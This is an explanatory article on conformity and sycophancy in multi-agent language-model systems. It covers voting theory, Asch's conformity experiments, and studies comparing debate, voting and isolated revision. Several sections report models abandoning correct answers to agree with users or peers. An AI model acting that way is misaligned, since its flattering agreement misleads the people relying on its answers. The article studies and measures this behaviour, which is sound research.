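# Conformity and sycophancy in multi-agent language-model systems: when adding agents helps or harms reasoning

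## Why a group of agents can reason better or worse than one

In a multi-agent language-model system, several agents work on the same task and read some of each other's text. Each agent is a running instance of a large language model with its own instructions and its own context (the text available to it when it writes an answer). The agents may all use the same model or different ones. Developers build these systems because one agent may catch another's mistake, and because a group can draw on more attempts, documents and lines of argument than a single agent. But an agent with the correct answer may also abandon it after reading that the others disagree, which can't happen to an agent working alone.

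Suppose three agents, A, B and C, are asked whether a lease allows the tenant to leave early, and the correct answer is no. Working alone, A and B answer yes and C answers no. Each then reads the other two answers, perhaps with the reasoning behind them, and answers again. This is called a debate, and it can run for one or more rounds. A and B are C's peers because C can see what they wrote. If C switches to yes, that is a harmful adoption, a change from a correct answer to a peer's wrong one. If C's reasoning persuades A to switch to no, that is a beneficial adoption.

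The system still has to turn three answers into one, and its method for doing so is called the aggregation rule. This might be a majority vote, or another agent, the synthesiser, might read everything and write the final answer. Developers can also vary the topology, which is the pattern of who sees whose messages and in what order. Here, each agent sees all the others' messages. In a pipeline, the agents act in sequence. A writes a draft, B revises it, and C works on B's version, possibly without ever seeing the original. One of them may be an auditor, assigned to check another agent's answer.

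Hao, Wu and colleagues (2026) recount in *Not All Flips Are Conformity* that early experiments reported better reasoning from debate than from a single agent, but later comparisons found no consistent advantage. The arithmetic of voting, worked out more than two centuries ago, explains much of both results.

### What a vote can gain

The standard argument for asking several people is a theorem that the French mathematician Condorcet proved in 1785. Suppose that each voter is right with probability *p*, independently of the others. The majority of three voters is right if all three are right, which has probability *p*³, or if exactly two are, which has probability 3*p*²(1 − *p*). The sum is 3*p*² − 2*p*³. If each voter is right 70% of the time, the majority is right 78.4% of the time with three voters and 83.7% with five, and this approaches 100% as the number of voters grows.

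The same arithmetic works against weak voters. If each is right 40% of the time, three voters reach only 35.2% and five reach 31.7%.

*Bridging Dependence* (2026), a study of voting theory, lists the assumptions behind the Condorcet jury theorem: voters are equally competent, each is right more often than wrong, each picks exactly one of two options, and they are independent. None of these assumptions fits real systems well. When agents differ in competence, a majority vote can be less accurate than the best agent alone. For example, if one agent is right 90% of the time, two others are right 60% of the time, and all three are independent, the majority is right 79.2% of the time.

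When a question has more than two options, agents that are right 40% of the time can still give the correct answer the most votes if their errors are spread over many wrong options. If the errors concentrate on one tempting wrong option, the two-option calculation roughly applies again.

### Shared errors and copying

The argument that a group can reason better than one agent depends mainly on the assumption that the agents' votes are statistically independent. Votes can be correlated even when no agent has influenced another, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Jury Theorems* (2021) calls it a tempting mistake to infer otherwise. Voters who never meet may still have seen the same misleading witness, learned the same method or worked in the same noisy room. Agents running on one model share its training, and usually the same wording of the question and the same retrieved documents,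 so when one errs, the others are more likely to err too.

An example shows how much shared errors can reduce the benefit of voting. Suppose each agent is right 80% of the time on five questions in six, but only 20% of the time on the sixth, which contains a trap. Each agent is then right 70% of the time overall. Suppose also that the agents err independently within each kind of question. A majority vote is right 76.4% of the time with three agents and 79.5% with five. Adding more agents raises accuracy towards a limit of 83.3%, because a larger group is more likely to be wrong on the trap questions. Even an unlimited number of these agents would do slightly worse than five agents with the same 70% accuracy whose errors were independent across all questions.

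| Number of voters | Independent, each right 70% | Independent, each right 40% | Each right 70% on average, with traps on one question in six | Each right 70%, all copy the first |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 70.0% | 40.0% | 70.0% | 70.0% |
| 3 | 78.4% | 35.2% | 76.4% | 70.0% |
| 5 | 83.7% | 31.7% | 79.5% | 70.0% |
| No limit | 100% | 0% | 83.3% | 70.0% |

This loss can be calculated from ρ, the average correlation between two agents' being right, where 0 means no relation and 1 means that they are always right or wrong together. For *N* agents, the variance of the share who are right is *p*(1 − *p*)/*N* multiplied by 1 + (*N* − 1)ρ. *Auditing Multi-Agent LLM Reasoning Trees Outperforms Majority Vote and LLM-as-Judge* (2026) uses this formula to explain why extra agents stop helping: as *N* grows, the variance approaches *p*(1 − *p*)ρ. *N* correlated agents therefore carry about as much information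 as *N*/(1 + (*N* − 1)ρ) independent ones, which is never more than 1/ρ. In the trap example ρ is about 0.24, so any number of such agents provides at most as much information as about four independent ones. Real correlations can be far higher. *Unanimously Bullish* (2026) measured a correlation of 0.96 among three companies' models making stock-market calls, which made their three votes equivalent to 1.03 independent votes. This count is only a rough guide to accuracy, since the correlation between pairs does not by itself determine how often three voters produce a correct majority.

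Copying also breaks independence. If B and C always repeat A's answer, the group has only one independent vote and its accuracy stays at 70%. If B and C each copy A half the time and otherwise answer independently, the majority is right 72.1% of the time, so most of the gain from voting is still lost. This happens because a single copier gives A's answer two of the three votes, which is already a majority.

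The two problems need different remedies. Hiding the agents' answers from each other until all have voted prevents copying, but it doesn't help when all three have read the same misleading document.

### When following the majority is the right move

An agent that changes its mind because others disagree may be reasoning well, so letting agents see each other's answers may sometimes help.

Suppose each agent in the two-option question is independently right 70% of the time. C answers no, then learns that A and B both answered yes. If the correct answer is yes, A and B are right and C is wrong, which has probability 0.7 × 0.7 × 0.3 = 0.147. If the correct answer is no, the probability of the same three answers is 0.3 × 0.3 × 0.7 = 0.063. With no other reason to favour either answer, C should now put the chance of yes at 0.147/(0.147 + 0.063), or 70%, and switch. In the lease example, this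 reasoning would have justified switching, but C would have ended up with the wrong answer.

Small changes to the example can change whether C should switch. If B copied A, there is only one independent vote on each side, and the odds are even. If 90% confidence in C's own answer is justified, C should keep it, because "no" is still about 62% likely to be correct. If agents of this kind are right only 40% of the time on this type of question, agreement between two of them is a reason to doubt their answer. C therefore needs information about how reliable its peers are and whether they reached their answers separately, which a list of answers alone doesn't provide.

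This is why a raw count of changed answers is poor evidence of a defect. *BASIL* (2025), a proposal for measuring sycophancy with probability theory, notes that a user prompt designed to apply pressure may also contain valid evidence, in which case changing the answer can be rational. Agents can also benefit from following their peers. Hao and colleagues showed agents running on GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, sets of four peer answers and varied how many were correct. Because the agents readily followed their peers, they were right only 5.6% of the time when all four peers were wrong. One correct peer raised their accuracy to 14.0%, two raised it to 61.2%, and three to 89.2%.

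If agents exchange only their answers and all adopt the majority's, each agent becomes more accurate, but the final vote is the same as it would have been without the exchange. For a debate to beat a vote, the agents must also share a fact that only one of them had or a reason that exposes a mistake. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes deliberation as members sharing the sources of their judgements. This gives each member a broader basis for judgement but also makes the members more alike. Members who start out alike have little to share. Three copies of one model reading the same document are nearly in that position, although one copy may still find a step that the other two missed.

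### Evidence and fitting in

Psychologists found the same ambiguity when they studied people. *Opinions and Social Pressure* (Asch, 1955) describes the best-known experiment, in which seven to nine male students said aloud which of three lines matched a standard line. Only one of them was a real subject. The others followed instructions, and on 12 of the 18 trials they all gave the same wrong answer before the subject's turn. People judging alone made mistakes less than 1% of the time, but the 123 subjects who faced a unanimous group gave its wrong answer on 36.8% of the trials where the group was wrong.

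Subjects erred 3.6% of the time against one opponent, 13.6% against two and 31.8% against three, and larger majorities added little. Breaking the unanimity had a much stronger effect. When one other person answered truthfully, subjects made only a quarter as many errors. Even a dissenter who was more wrong than the majority reduced errors to 9%, so a dissenter helps partly by showing that disagreement is possible, whether or not the dissenter is right.

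Later studies have replicated the result, though with somewhat less conformity. Franzen and Mader (2023), in *The power of social influence*, repeated the experiment with 210 subjects in Switzerland and found an error rate of 33%, or 25% when they paid subjects for correct answers. They also cite an analysis of 44 close replications in which the average error rate was 25%. Textbooks tend to emphasize the third of responses that conformed. Lönnqvist (2026), in *Manufacturing Pessimism*, objects that roughly 68% of the responses under pressure were independent, and Asch reported that about a quarter of his subjects never gave in.

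Some of those who yielded told Asch that they had concluded "I am wrong, they are right". Others went along so as not to spoil his results. In the same year Deutsch and Gerard named these motives in *A Study of Normative and Informational Social Influences upon Individual Judgment*. Informational influence is an influence to accept what another person reports "as evidence about reality". Normative influence is an influence to meet other people's expectations, whether or not one shares their beliefs. Deutsch and Gerard illustrate informational influence with a measuring instrument. Someone who misjudges the length of a line and then learns that a trusted instrument gives a different length will probably reconsider. This influence isn't normative, because an instrument has no expectations to meet.

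Deutsch and Gerard then tried to separate the motives with a version of Asch's task. Students who answered face to face made an average of 7.08 errors in the direction of the group. Students who sat behind partitions and pressed a button made 5.92, which was still more than people make alone, so some of the influence remained even with much less social exposure. Offering theatre tickets to the groups with the fewest errors raised the average to 12.47, apparently because the students now felt bound to their group. Seven of the 15 students in this condition spontaneously mentioned an obligation to the others. The conditions were too small for precise estimates, but the increase with the reward is large.

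### Conformity and sycophancy in language models

Language models raise both possibilities again, but a model's own account of its motives is unreliable. Conformity is changing one's answer to match peers because they hold it, while sycophancy is agreeing with a user or another agent at the expense of accuracy. The usual explanation for sycophancy is that models are trained on people's ratings of their answers, and raters may reward agreement. An agent that gives up a correct answer to please an insistent peer shows both behaviours, but one that corrects a mistake by following the majority has conformed without being sycophantic.

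Models that yield more to users also tend to yield more to peers, but the relationship is loose. In *Human-like Social Compliance in Large Language Models*, Zhang and Chen (2026) tested 15 models against a single authoritative user and against three agents that agreed with each other. Differences in how often the models yielded to the user accounted for 31% of the variation in how often they yielded to the agents. Zhang and Chen take this as a sign of one underlying susceptibility. But more than two thirds of the variation is unexplained, so the result only weakly supports judging a model's behaviour among peers from its behaviour with users.

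Models can also give in to users because of uncertainty rather than sycophancy. Guo, Yan and colleagues (2026), in *It's Not Always Sycophancy*, sampled each model's answer to a question many times before having a user suggest a different, wrong option. On economics questions, seven models switched an average of 10.1% of the time when all their samples had agreed, and 37.6% when the samples had varied. The higher rate looks more like an effect of uncertainty, although the method counts a model as certain even if it repeats the same mistake every time.

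Models may conform even without a peer. In *Most LLM Conformity Needs No Speaker*, Hu and Qu (2026) inserted six unattributed lines asserting a wrong answer, and six small models abandoned 66.5% of their initially correct answers. Attributing the lines to a panel of experts raised this to 79.4%, while a plain request to double-check changed 10.3%. Because the unattributed lines gave the models no one to fit in with, most of the effect looks closer to informational influence, or to a cruder effect of repeated text, than to normative influence.

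Adding one truthful partner, which reduced conformity in Asch's experiments, does not reliably reduce it in language models either. In *LLMs Trust Their Own*, Soffer, Shwartz-Ziv and Shani (2026) gave 12 models a group label and showed them a wrong majority with the same label. The models conformed 16.7% of the time. Adding one correct ally from that group barely changed the rate (16.4%), and a correct ally from the other group raised it to 21.4%. A developer who adds a single dissenting agent may therefore see no drop in conformity.

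## Testing whether extra agents beat cheaper alternatives

A developer needs to know whether a multi-agent system answers better than a cheaper alternative. Suppose five agents answer a question separately, then revise their answers in two rounds of debate, for a total of 15 model calls. If the final vote is more accurate than a single call, the agents may have learned from each other's work. But the gain could also come from drawing five first answers instead of one, giving every agent two chances to revise, or producing much more text. Each of these is possible without showing any agent a peer's answer, so each needs its own baseline.

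| Baseline | What it includes | What a debate's win over it establishes |
|---|---|---|
| One call | A single attempt | The system as a whole helps, for whatever reason |
| One agent asked to reconsider, or to reason for longer | Revision and extra reasoning | A second look by one agent doesn't explain the gain |
| A vote over independent answers | Several attempts | Having more attempts doesn't explain the gain |
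| Isolated agents that reconsider and then vote | Several attempts and revision | The peers' messages made the difference |
| A debate whose messages come from other questions | Several attempts, revision and long prompts | The content of the messages made the difference |

The last two baselines are less common, but they matter because a debate could beat both a single reconsidering agent and a plain vote even if the peers' messages contributed nothing. It could beat the single agent by having more votes, and the plain vote by allowing revision.

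### Matching the budget

The baseline also needs a comparable budget, and debates cost more than their number of calls suggests because agents have to read each other's answers. Sajjadi Mohammadabadi (2026), in *PACE*, a method for making these comparisons, gives a formula for the cost. Let *K* agents debate for *T* rounds, with each agent reading its peers' latest answers from the second round on. Let *r* be the answer's share of the tokens in a first-round call (tokens are the word fragments that models read and write). The debate then uses as many tokens as this number of independent answers:

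*k* = *KT* + (*T* − 1)*K*(*K* − 1)*r*

With five agents, three rounds and answers as long as the prompt, *r* is 0.5 and *k* is 35, so the fair comparison for this 15-call debate is a vote over 35 independent answers. If the agents reread the messages from all earlier rounds, *k* rises above 50.

A debate and a baseline can be compared even if their token budgets aren't exactly equal. If the baseline uses no more tokens than the debate and is at least as accurate, the debate's token use isn't justified. To claim a gain from debate, the developer needs a baseline that used at least as many tokens. Even then, as Sajjadi Mohammadabadi points out, the debate has beaten only that baseline, not every way of using the same budget without communication between agents.

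A comparison can also match cost or time instead of tokens. Many of the extra tokens in a debate are input, which providers usually charge less for than output, so debate may compare better at equal cost than at equal tokens. However, independent answers can be generated at the same time, while each round of a debate has to wait for the previous one. A developer should choose which budget to match before looking at the results.

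### Early gains and stronger baselines

Many of the experiments below test the debate procedure that Du, Li and colleagues introduced in *Improving Factuality and Reasoning in Language Models through Multiagent Debate* (2023). Several instances of a model answer a question and then debate until they converge, as Meiklejohn summarizes it in *Getting Up to Speed on Multi-Agent Systems, Part 5* (2026). Du and colleagues reported better results from debate than from a single agent or a majority vote. *Should We Be Going MAD?* (Smit, Grinsztajn and colleagues, 2024) found debate no better than strong single-agent methods and sensitive to its settings.

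Sajjadi Mohammadabadi extracted 28 multi-agent configurations from Smit and colleagues' results. On average, they were exactly as accurate as a single call and 2.1 percentage points less accurate than baselines that sampled several answers. They beat those baselines in 21% of comparisons.

The same pattern appeared across a larger set of nine studies. In comparisons that included both a single call and several sampled answers as baselines, the multi-agent system beat the single call 123 times, but in 53 of those cases it did not beat the sampled answers. Across all comparisons with a sampled or budget-matched baseline, the multi-agent systems scored an average of 4.2 points lower than the baseline and did not beat it in 74% of comparisons.

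Six of the nine studies were sceptical audits, so these averages can't be used to estimate how often multi-agent systems help in general. This selection matters less for the 53 lost advantages, because they came from changing the baseline while keeping the system the same. The results also depend on the choice of budget. When Tran and Kiela (2026), one of the nine studies, gave both sides equal numbers of reasoning tokens, the multi-agent systems trailed by only 0.7 points on average and were ahead in 32 of 96 configurations.

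### Debate against its own first answers

In *Debate or Vote*, Choi, Zhu and Li (2025) had five agents answer separately, recorded the majority answer as a baseline, and then had the agents debate. The vote takes less compute than the debate because it needs only those first answers. They tested both on seven benchmarks with two small open models, Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B. The table gives accuracy in percent. Its debate results come from two rounds in which every agent saw all the others' answers.

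| Benchmark | Qwen: one agent | Qwen: debate | Qwen: vote | Llama: one agent | Llama: debate | Llama: vote |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic | 81.4 | 76.0 | 99.0 | 73.2 | 82.0 | 89.0 |
| School maths problems (GSM8K) | 87.1 | 88.7 | 94.0 | 73.9 | 79.3 | 87.3 |
| Professional medicine | 78.7 | 80.5 | 79.4 | 74.4 | 78.7 | 82.0 |
| Formal logic | 49.0 | 55.6 | 54.0 | 37.9 | 52.4 | 51.6 |
| Sentence completion (HellaSwag) | 78.8 | 80.3 | 80.3 | 62.7 | 67.7 | 69.3 |
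| Common sense (CommonsenseQA) | 81.5 | 85.7 | 83.0 | 67.7 | 72.7 | 78.0 |
| Predicting human preferences (HH-RLHF) | 47.7 | 49.7 | 48.7 | 44.4 | 52.3 | 49.7 |
| Average | 72.0 | 73.8 | 76.9 | 62.0 | 69.3 | 72.4 |

Averaged over both models, debate scores 4.5 points higher than a single agent. Voting alone scores 7.6 points higher than a single agent, so the debate that followed the vote lowered the score by 3.1 points.

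Voting's average lead with Qwen comes entirely from the two mathematical benchmarks, and debate leads by 1.3 points on the other five. With Llama, voting leads by 1.4 points on those five. Many of the differences are tiny. On formal logic, Qwen answered 70 of 126 questions correctly with debate and 68 with voting. The data therefore support the claim that debate has no reliable advantage, but not the claim that voting is better on every kind of question.

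Longer debates didn't help. Qwen's average fell from 73.8% after two rounds to 71.1% after three and 70.5% after five. Choi and colleagues also tried the larger Qwen2.5-32B on two of the benchmarks, where the best debates scored within half a point of the vote.

Choi and colleagues found a possible reason, unrelated to reasoning, why earlier work favoured debate. The program that extracts each agent's final answer from its text may mark a correct answer wrong because of its format. With the extraction method of Du and colleagues, Qwen scored 75.3% with debate and 67.0% with voting on GSM8K. When Choi and colleagues told the agents to finish with an answer in a fixed format, voting did better, with 94.0% against 88.7% for debate. Anyone comparing systems should therefore count unreadable answers separately for each condition.

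### The martingale argument

Choi and colleagues also offer a theory of why debate adds so little. They model an agent's belief in the right answer during debate as a martingale, a random process whose expected next value equals its current value. A particular debate can raise or lower that belief, but under the model's assumptions debate doesn't change it on average.

Each agent's belief can be modelled as an urn of balls, with one colour for each possible answer. To answer, the agent draws a ball at random and puts it back. It then reads the answers of *n* agents, including its own, and adds one ball of the matching colour for each. If the urn holds *S* balls and *a* of them stand for the right answer, the agent's belief in that answer is *p* = *a*/*S*, which is also its chance of giving it.

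If *c* of the *n* answers are right, the new belief is (*a* + *c*)/(*S* + *n*). The number *c* is random, but its expected value is the sum of the *n* agents' chances of being right. If their average chance is *p*, that sum is *np*. Since *a* equals *Sp*, the expected new belief is

(*Sp* + *np*)/(*S* + *n*) = *p*.

For example, if three agents each start with an urn holding three balls for the right answer and two for a wrong one, each has a 60% chance of being right. After every agent reads all three answers, each urn holds eight balls.

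| Right answers among the three | Probability | New belief in the right answer | Accuracy of a vote in the next round |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 6.4% | 37.5% | 31.6% |
| 1 | 28.8% | 50.0% | 50.0% |
| 2 | 43.2% | 62.5% | 68.4% |
| 3 | 21.6% | 75.0% | 84.4% |
| Weighted average | | 60.0% | 64.2% |

The average belief is still 60%. A vote before the debate would have been right 64.8% of the time, so the debate has made the vote slightly worse. The agents' beliefs now depend on the same three answers, so the agents are more often wrong at the same time.

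The theorem requires that the agents whose answers an agent reads have, on average, the same belief as that agent. This holds when identical agents all see each other, but it can fail when they don't. Suppose three agents stand in a line, and each outer agent sees only itself and the middle one. Each starts with one right ball and one wrong ball, and only the first agent answers correctly. Their beliefs become 50%, 40% and 25%, with an average of 38.3%. The middle agent reads all three, so its expected belief in the next round falls from 40% to 39.4%. The change is small, and Choi and colleagues expect short debates on such networks to stay close to a martingale.

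A more serious limitation is that a peer's answer adds one ball regardless of whether it is correct or what reasons come with it. The model therefore leaves out persuasion, which debate is supposed to provide. If correct arguments tend to convince agents more than mistaken ones do, the average belief in the correct answer will rise. Choi and colleagues imitated this effect by preventing agents from changing a correct answer, which raised Qwen's accuracy on formal logic after five rounds of debate from 50.0% to 68.3%. This method requires the answer key, so it can't be used in practice, but it gives an idea of how much debate could gain if agents never abandoned a correct answer.

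The result also depends on each agent choosing an answer with probability proportional to its belief in that answer. If agents instead adopted the majority answer, each would become more accurate without making their combined vote more accurate, as the previous section explained.

The measured accuracies only partly fit the theory that debate is neutral on average. From the first debate round to the fifth, the average accuracy of individual Qwen agents changed by about a point or less on four of the seven benchmarks. But it fell by about 4.5 points on each of the two mathematical benchmarks, and from 49.4% to 40.5% on formal logic. The first exchange may have caused even larger changes. Qwen got 81.4% of the arithmetic questions right when answering alone, but its agents averaged 54.0% in the first debate round, a drop too large for the theory to explain.

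### Equal tokens and messages about other questions

In Choi and colleagues' comparison, the vote used fewer tokens than the debate. Sajjadi Mohammadabadi compared voting and debate at closer token counts, using Llama-3.1-8B on 250 questions from MMLU-Pro, a difficult multiple-choice test. Five agents debating for three rounds answered 56.7% of the questions correctly and used 19,571 tokens per question. A vote over 16 independent answers was correct on 58.1% and used 13,982 tokens per question. The 95% interval for the difference runs from 6.5 points in favour of voting to 3.5 in favour of debate, so a small benefit from debate remains possible.

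The two methods differed more in how they failed. All five debating agents agreed on a wrong answer on 16.4% of the questions, while five independent answers did so on 2.4%. A system that treats agreement as a sign of confidence would therefore give confident wrong answers more often after a debate.

Sajjadi Mohammadabadi also replaced the peers' messages with answers to other questions, cut or repeated to match the originals' length. Accuracy was 55.0%, 1.7 points below the real debate. Most of what the debate achieved evidently didn't depend on the agents reading relevant messages.

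### Reconsidering without peers

*The Cost of Consensus* (Bertalanič and Fortuna, 2026) provides the most detailed comparison of debate with revision in isolation. It tested teams of ten agents running on the same model over three rounds. In the debate, each agent read the answers and shortened reasoning of its nine peers. In the condition called self-correction, ten isolated agents received the same request to revise but saw only their own previous answers. In a third condition, the agents read reasoning about unrelated problems. All three conditions ended with a vote.

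The two tasks were GSM-Hard, a set of school maths problems with unusually large numbers, and MMLU-Hard, a set of multiple-choice questions on physics, mathematics, logic, econometrics and accounting. Qwen answered 1,017 GSM-Hard problems, and every other combination of model and task used 100 questions. Every experiment was run three times.

| Task and model | One call | Debate | Isolated revision | Unrelated messages | Tokens: debate | Tokens: isolated revision |
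|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM-Hard, Qwen2.5-7B | 25.6% | 58.8% | 61.0% | 63.2% | 18,240 | 5,396 |
| GSM-Hard, Ministral-3-8B | 24.7% | 20.7% | 48.3% | 31.3% | 23,816 | 10,707 |
| GSM-Hard, Llama-3.1-8B | 19.7% | 39.3% | 41.0% | 40.3% | 17,809 | 5,335 |
| MMLU-Hard, Qwen2.5-7B | 57.3% | 60.7% | 66.7% | 65.0% | 17,401 | 6,170 |
| MMLU-Hard, Ministral-3-8B | 53.7% | 62.0% | 65.3% | 65.3% | 28,631 | 12,831 |
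| MMLU-Hard, Llama-3.1-8B | 46.0% | 45.0% | 47.7% | 43.7% | 18,723 | 7,009 |

Isolated revision was more accurate than debate in all six rows and used less than half as many tokens, although debate appears to more than double Qwen's accuracy on GSM-Hard when compared with a single call. The differences between debate and isolated revision for Llama were too small to be statistically significant. Debate's deficit for Qwen on MMLU-Hard also depends on the settings. When Bertalanič and Fortuna made the agents' answers more random, debate scored 61.7% and isolated revision 60.0%, a difference well within chance. Overall, debate seems to have given no reliable benefit for its extra tokens, and it seriously hurt accuracy in one case, Ministral on GSM-Hard. Hao and colleagues, in the work on answer changes discussed earlier, likewise found debate and self-reflection equally accurate.

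The single call in this experiment was a weak baseline because its prompt asked for at most four lines of reasoning. When Bertalanič and Fortuna used a longer prompt that gave one agent more room to reason and told it to work carefully, Llama's accuracy on GSM-Hard rose from 19.7% to 40.0%, slightly above the ten-agent debate, with a sixteenth of the tokens. Qwen reached 66.7% on MMLU-Hard with 619 tokens, but only 43.5% on GSM-Hard, far below the debate's 58.8%. The longer prompt reduced Ministral's accuracy on GSM-Hard to 18.7%. Tests of multi-agent systems therefore need one careful agent as a baseline, even though it can't always replace a team.

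Unreadable answers also affected this comparison. With a limit of 350 output tokens on MMLU-Hard, 82.2% of the debating Ministral agents' final-round outputs ended before giving an answer, and debate trailed isolated revision by 26.3 points. With a limit of 1,024 tokens, the limit used in the table, the gap was 3.3 points.

### Two figures that are easy to misread

Bertalanič and Fortuna report a "modal sycophancy rate" of up to 85.5%, for Qwen on MMLU-Hard. This is the share of agents whose final-round answer matched their peers' most common answer from the round before. They describe this as agents abandoning their own reasoning, but it's unclear whether the figure leaves out agents that already held that answer. The rate also includes matches with a correct majority, so it doesn't measure how often agents gave up a correct answer. Of the agents that had a correct answer, 12.9% gave it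 up.

The other figure, 90.1%, is the average share of agents that gave their team's most common answer at the end of the same debates. That share was already 87.2% before any agent had read a peer's answer, so the debate raised agreement by about three points. Isolated revision lowered it to 81.7%. Most of the agreement came from running ten copies of one model on the same question.

The rates at which agents changed their answers can also mislead, because they apply to groups of different sizes. In these debates, 18.9% of wrong agents became right, and 12.9% of right agents became wrong. Bertalanič and Fortuna blame the vote for the lack of a gain, but a simpler explanation is that more agents were right than wrong. If 60 of 100 agents are right, about 7.7 of them switch to a wrong answer, while about 7.6 of the 40 wrong agents correct themselves. Sajjadi Mohammadabadi shows that, if the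 rates are constant, accuracy falls whenever the share of right agents exceeds the correction rate divided by the sum of the two rates. Here that threshold is 59.4%, and the agents' final accuracy was 59.9%.

### How much each further agent adds

If ten agents do no better than a cheaper baseline, a developer might try three or thirty instead. A second study, *The Ringelmann Effect in Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (Bertalanič and Fortuna, 2026), measured how the diversity of a team's answers changes with its size. Its main measure of effective team size is 2 to the power of *H*, where *H* is the Shannon entropy of the answers in bits. The effective size is 1 for a unanimous team and 2 for a team split evenly between two answers.

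They fitted the results for *N* agents with the curve

*N*<sub>eff</sub> = *N*/(1 + *c*(*N* − 1)*N*<sup>−β</sup>).

This is the formula for correlated votes from the previous section, with the correlation replaced by *cN*<sup>−β</sup>, where β determines how quickly the correlation falls as the team grows. If β is 0, the correlation stays at *c* and the effective size cannot exceed 1/*c*. If β is between 0 and 1, the effective size keeps growing, but more slowly than the number of agents.

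For Qwen2.5-7B agents that debated with all their peers, β was about 0 on all three tasks. The limits were about 1.2 on MMLU-Hard, 1.8 on GSM-Hard and 1.2 on GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions. On GSM-Hard, the fitted curve gives an effective size of 1.5 for five agents and 1.7 for thirty, so the last 25 agents add almost nothing. Thirty agents that revised without relevant peer messages reached an effective size of about 6. A developer can estimate the curve from small teams, since fits to teams of up to five agents predicted the results for thirty with an average error of at most 12%.

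However, effective size measures diversity and is a poor guide to accuracy. Ten agents that all solve a problem correctly have an effective size of 1. On GSM-Hard, effective size was larger without debate partly because the agents made many different mistakes. When Bertalanič and Fortuna instead measured how often agents were right or wrong together, the advantage of isolated agents levelled off too. In their tests, only mixing different models raised the limit.

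In *Scaling Behavior of Single LLM-Driven Multi-Agent Systems*, Li, Gu and colleagues (2026) measured how accuracy changed with one to eight agents. The agents spoke in sequence for three rounds, each reading everything said so far, and then the first agent wrote the final answer. Adding agents generally didn't help models with 7 or 8 billion parameters, while accuracy for models with 70 or 72 billion often rose and then fell. Because longer conversations also mean longer prompts, they repeated the test with neutral filler that kept prompt length constant. Qwen2.5-72B's accuracy on abstract algebra still rose from 60.8% with two agents to 72.6% with four, then fell to 64.7% with eight.

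These percentages rest on 17 questions, each asked three times. The peak is 37 correct answers out of 51, compared with 31 for two agents and 33 for eight. The drop for Llama-3.1-70B on logical reasoning is more convincing because it is larger. Its score fell 27.5 points, or 14 answers out of 51, between one agent and eight. Li and colleagues limit their claim that performance rises and then falls to systems in which at least two team sizes do as well as a single agent, which partly builds the rise into the finding. Their data are a good reason to test several team sizes, but they don't show which size is best.

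### Where extra agents have helped

*Do More Agents Help?* (Fu, Fang and colleagues, 2026) reports a broader comparison using GPT-4.1, a much larger OpenAI model. Six multi-agent workflows and a single agent had the same tools and scoring, and were tested three times on 3,302 tasks from ten benchmarks. One workflow, EvoAgent, beat the single agent in all three runs, with an average score of 79.7% compared with 76.7%. The other five scored 1.7 to 8.8 points below the single agent.

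The averages hide large gains on particular tasks. Debate was 9.7 points better than the single agent on HumanEval, a set of programming problems, although it was 2.0 points worse overall and used 1.39 times the tokens. ChatEval, another workflow, gained 22.3 points on IFEval, which tests whether models follow precise instructions about their output, but it used 4.34 times the tokens overall. A follow-up should compare these workflows with several single-agent attempts that use the same total number of tokens, because Fu and colleagues matched the model and tools but not the tokens. *The Illusion of Multi-Agent Advantage* (2026) reports that workflows that generate their agents automatically, as EvoAgent does, consistently did worse than single agents and cost more.

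Dividing the work can also change which mistakes a system makes without making it more accurate. In *The More the Better?*, Liu (2026) had language models check credit memos against six requirements. On three models, a team of three agents, each responsible for two requirements, caught 8 to 10 percentage points more of one class of defects than a single agent did, but it also raised more false alarms. Balanced accuracy, which gives equal weight to catching defects and to passing sound work, changed by at most 2 points, while the team used 2.2 to 2.4 times as many tokens. On two of the models, running the single agent three times and flagging anything it flagged even once gave higher balanced accuracy than the team. This comparison was exploratory, but it suggests that when a missed defect would do serious harm, the union of several independent checks may be a better low-cost baseline than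 a majority vote.

The case for extra agents looks stronger when they gather information as they work. *AgentFugue* (2026) describes copies of one agent that share findings through a common hub while searching the web for answers to 100 difficult questions. As the team grew from one agent towards five, the agents' average accuracy rose sharply, and each made fewer searches and page visits. Voting can't explain this gain, because adding isolated copies doesn't change their average accuracy. A single agent given the whole team's search budget might still do as well. Whether it does may depend on how capable it already is, since *Capable language models can outgrow the benefits of collaboration* identifies single-agent performance as the best predictor of whether coordination helps.

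## Measuring conformity from changes in answers

An accuracy comparison can show that a debate helps or hurts, but not how, because the harmful and beneficial cases of agents adopting each other's answers can cancel out. A developer has to track individual answers to see both.

The experimenter asks the agent the question in private and records its answer, then shows it the peers' answers, with or without their reasoning, and asks again. The first answer has to come before any peer's message enters the agent's context, or it may already reflect the peers' influence. Each change then falls into one of six cells.

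| Change | A peer gave the new answer | No peer gave it |
|---|---|---|
| Right to wrong | Harmful adoption | New error |
| Wrong to right | Beneficial adoption | Independent correction |
| Wrong to a different wrong answer | Adoption of another error | Another error |

The harmful and beneficial adoption rates need different denominators. Only an agent that starts with a correct answer can make a harmful adoption, so the harmful rate is the fraction of initially correct agents that adopt a wrong answer. The beneficial rate is the fraction of initially wrong agents that adopt the correct answer. A stricter version limits the denominator to initially wrong agents with at least one correct peer.

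Changes from one wrong answer to another don't affect any agent's accuracy, but they can change the outcome of a vote. Suppose two of five agents are right and the other three each give a different wrong answer. The right answer wins with two votes. If the three wrong agents then settle on one of their answers, that wrong answer wins by three votes to two, although no agent has gone from right to wrong.

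### Scripted peers

The early experiments copied Asch's design but used written answers in place of the students he had instructed. In *Conformity in Large Language Models*, Zhu, Zhang and colleagues (2024) first asked each model a question on its own, then put the question in a dialogue in which one to nine earlier participants had all chosen the same wrong answer. The conformity level is the share of questions on which the model gives the group's answer, and the resistance level is the share on which it repeats its own. The two need not add up to 100%, because a model can give a third answer. Models often did so on open factual questions and on counting objects, so counting lost correct answers would have overstated how often they followed the group.

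As a control, Zhu and colleagues had the other participants give randomly chosen wrong answers. Llama-3-8B's accuracy then barely changed as the number of participants grew, whereas it fell sharply when the participants were unanimous. The dialogue format alone therefore doesn't explain the effect. The model also conformed more in subjects where it was less accurate (correlation of −0.777 across 57 subjects).

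Of the factual questions, Zhu and colleagues kept only those that the model had answered correctly, because a wrong first answer could be either a false memory or a guess. The factual tests can therefore measure only the harm that peers do, since there are no wrong answers left to correct.

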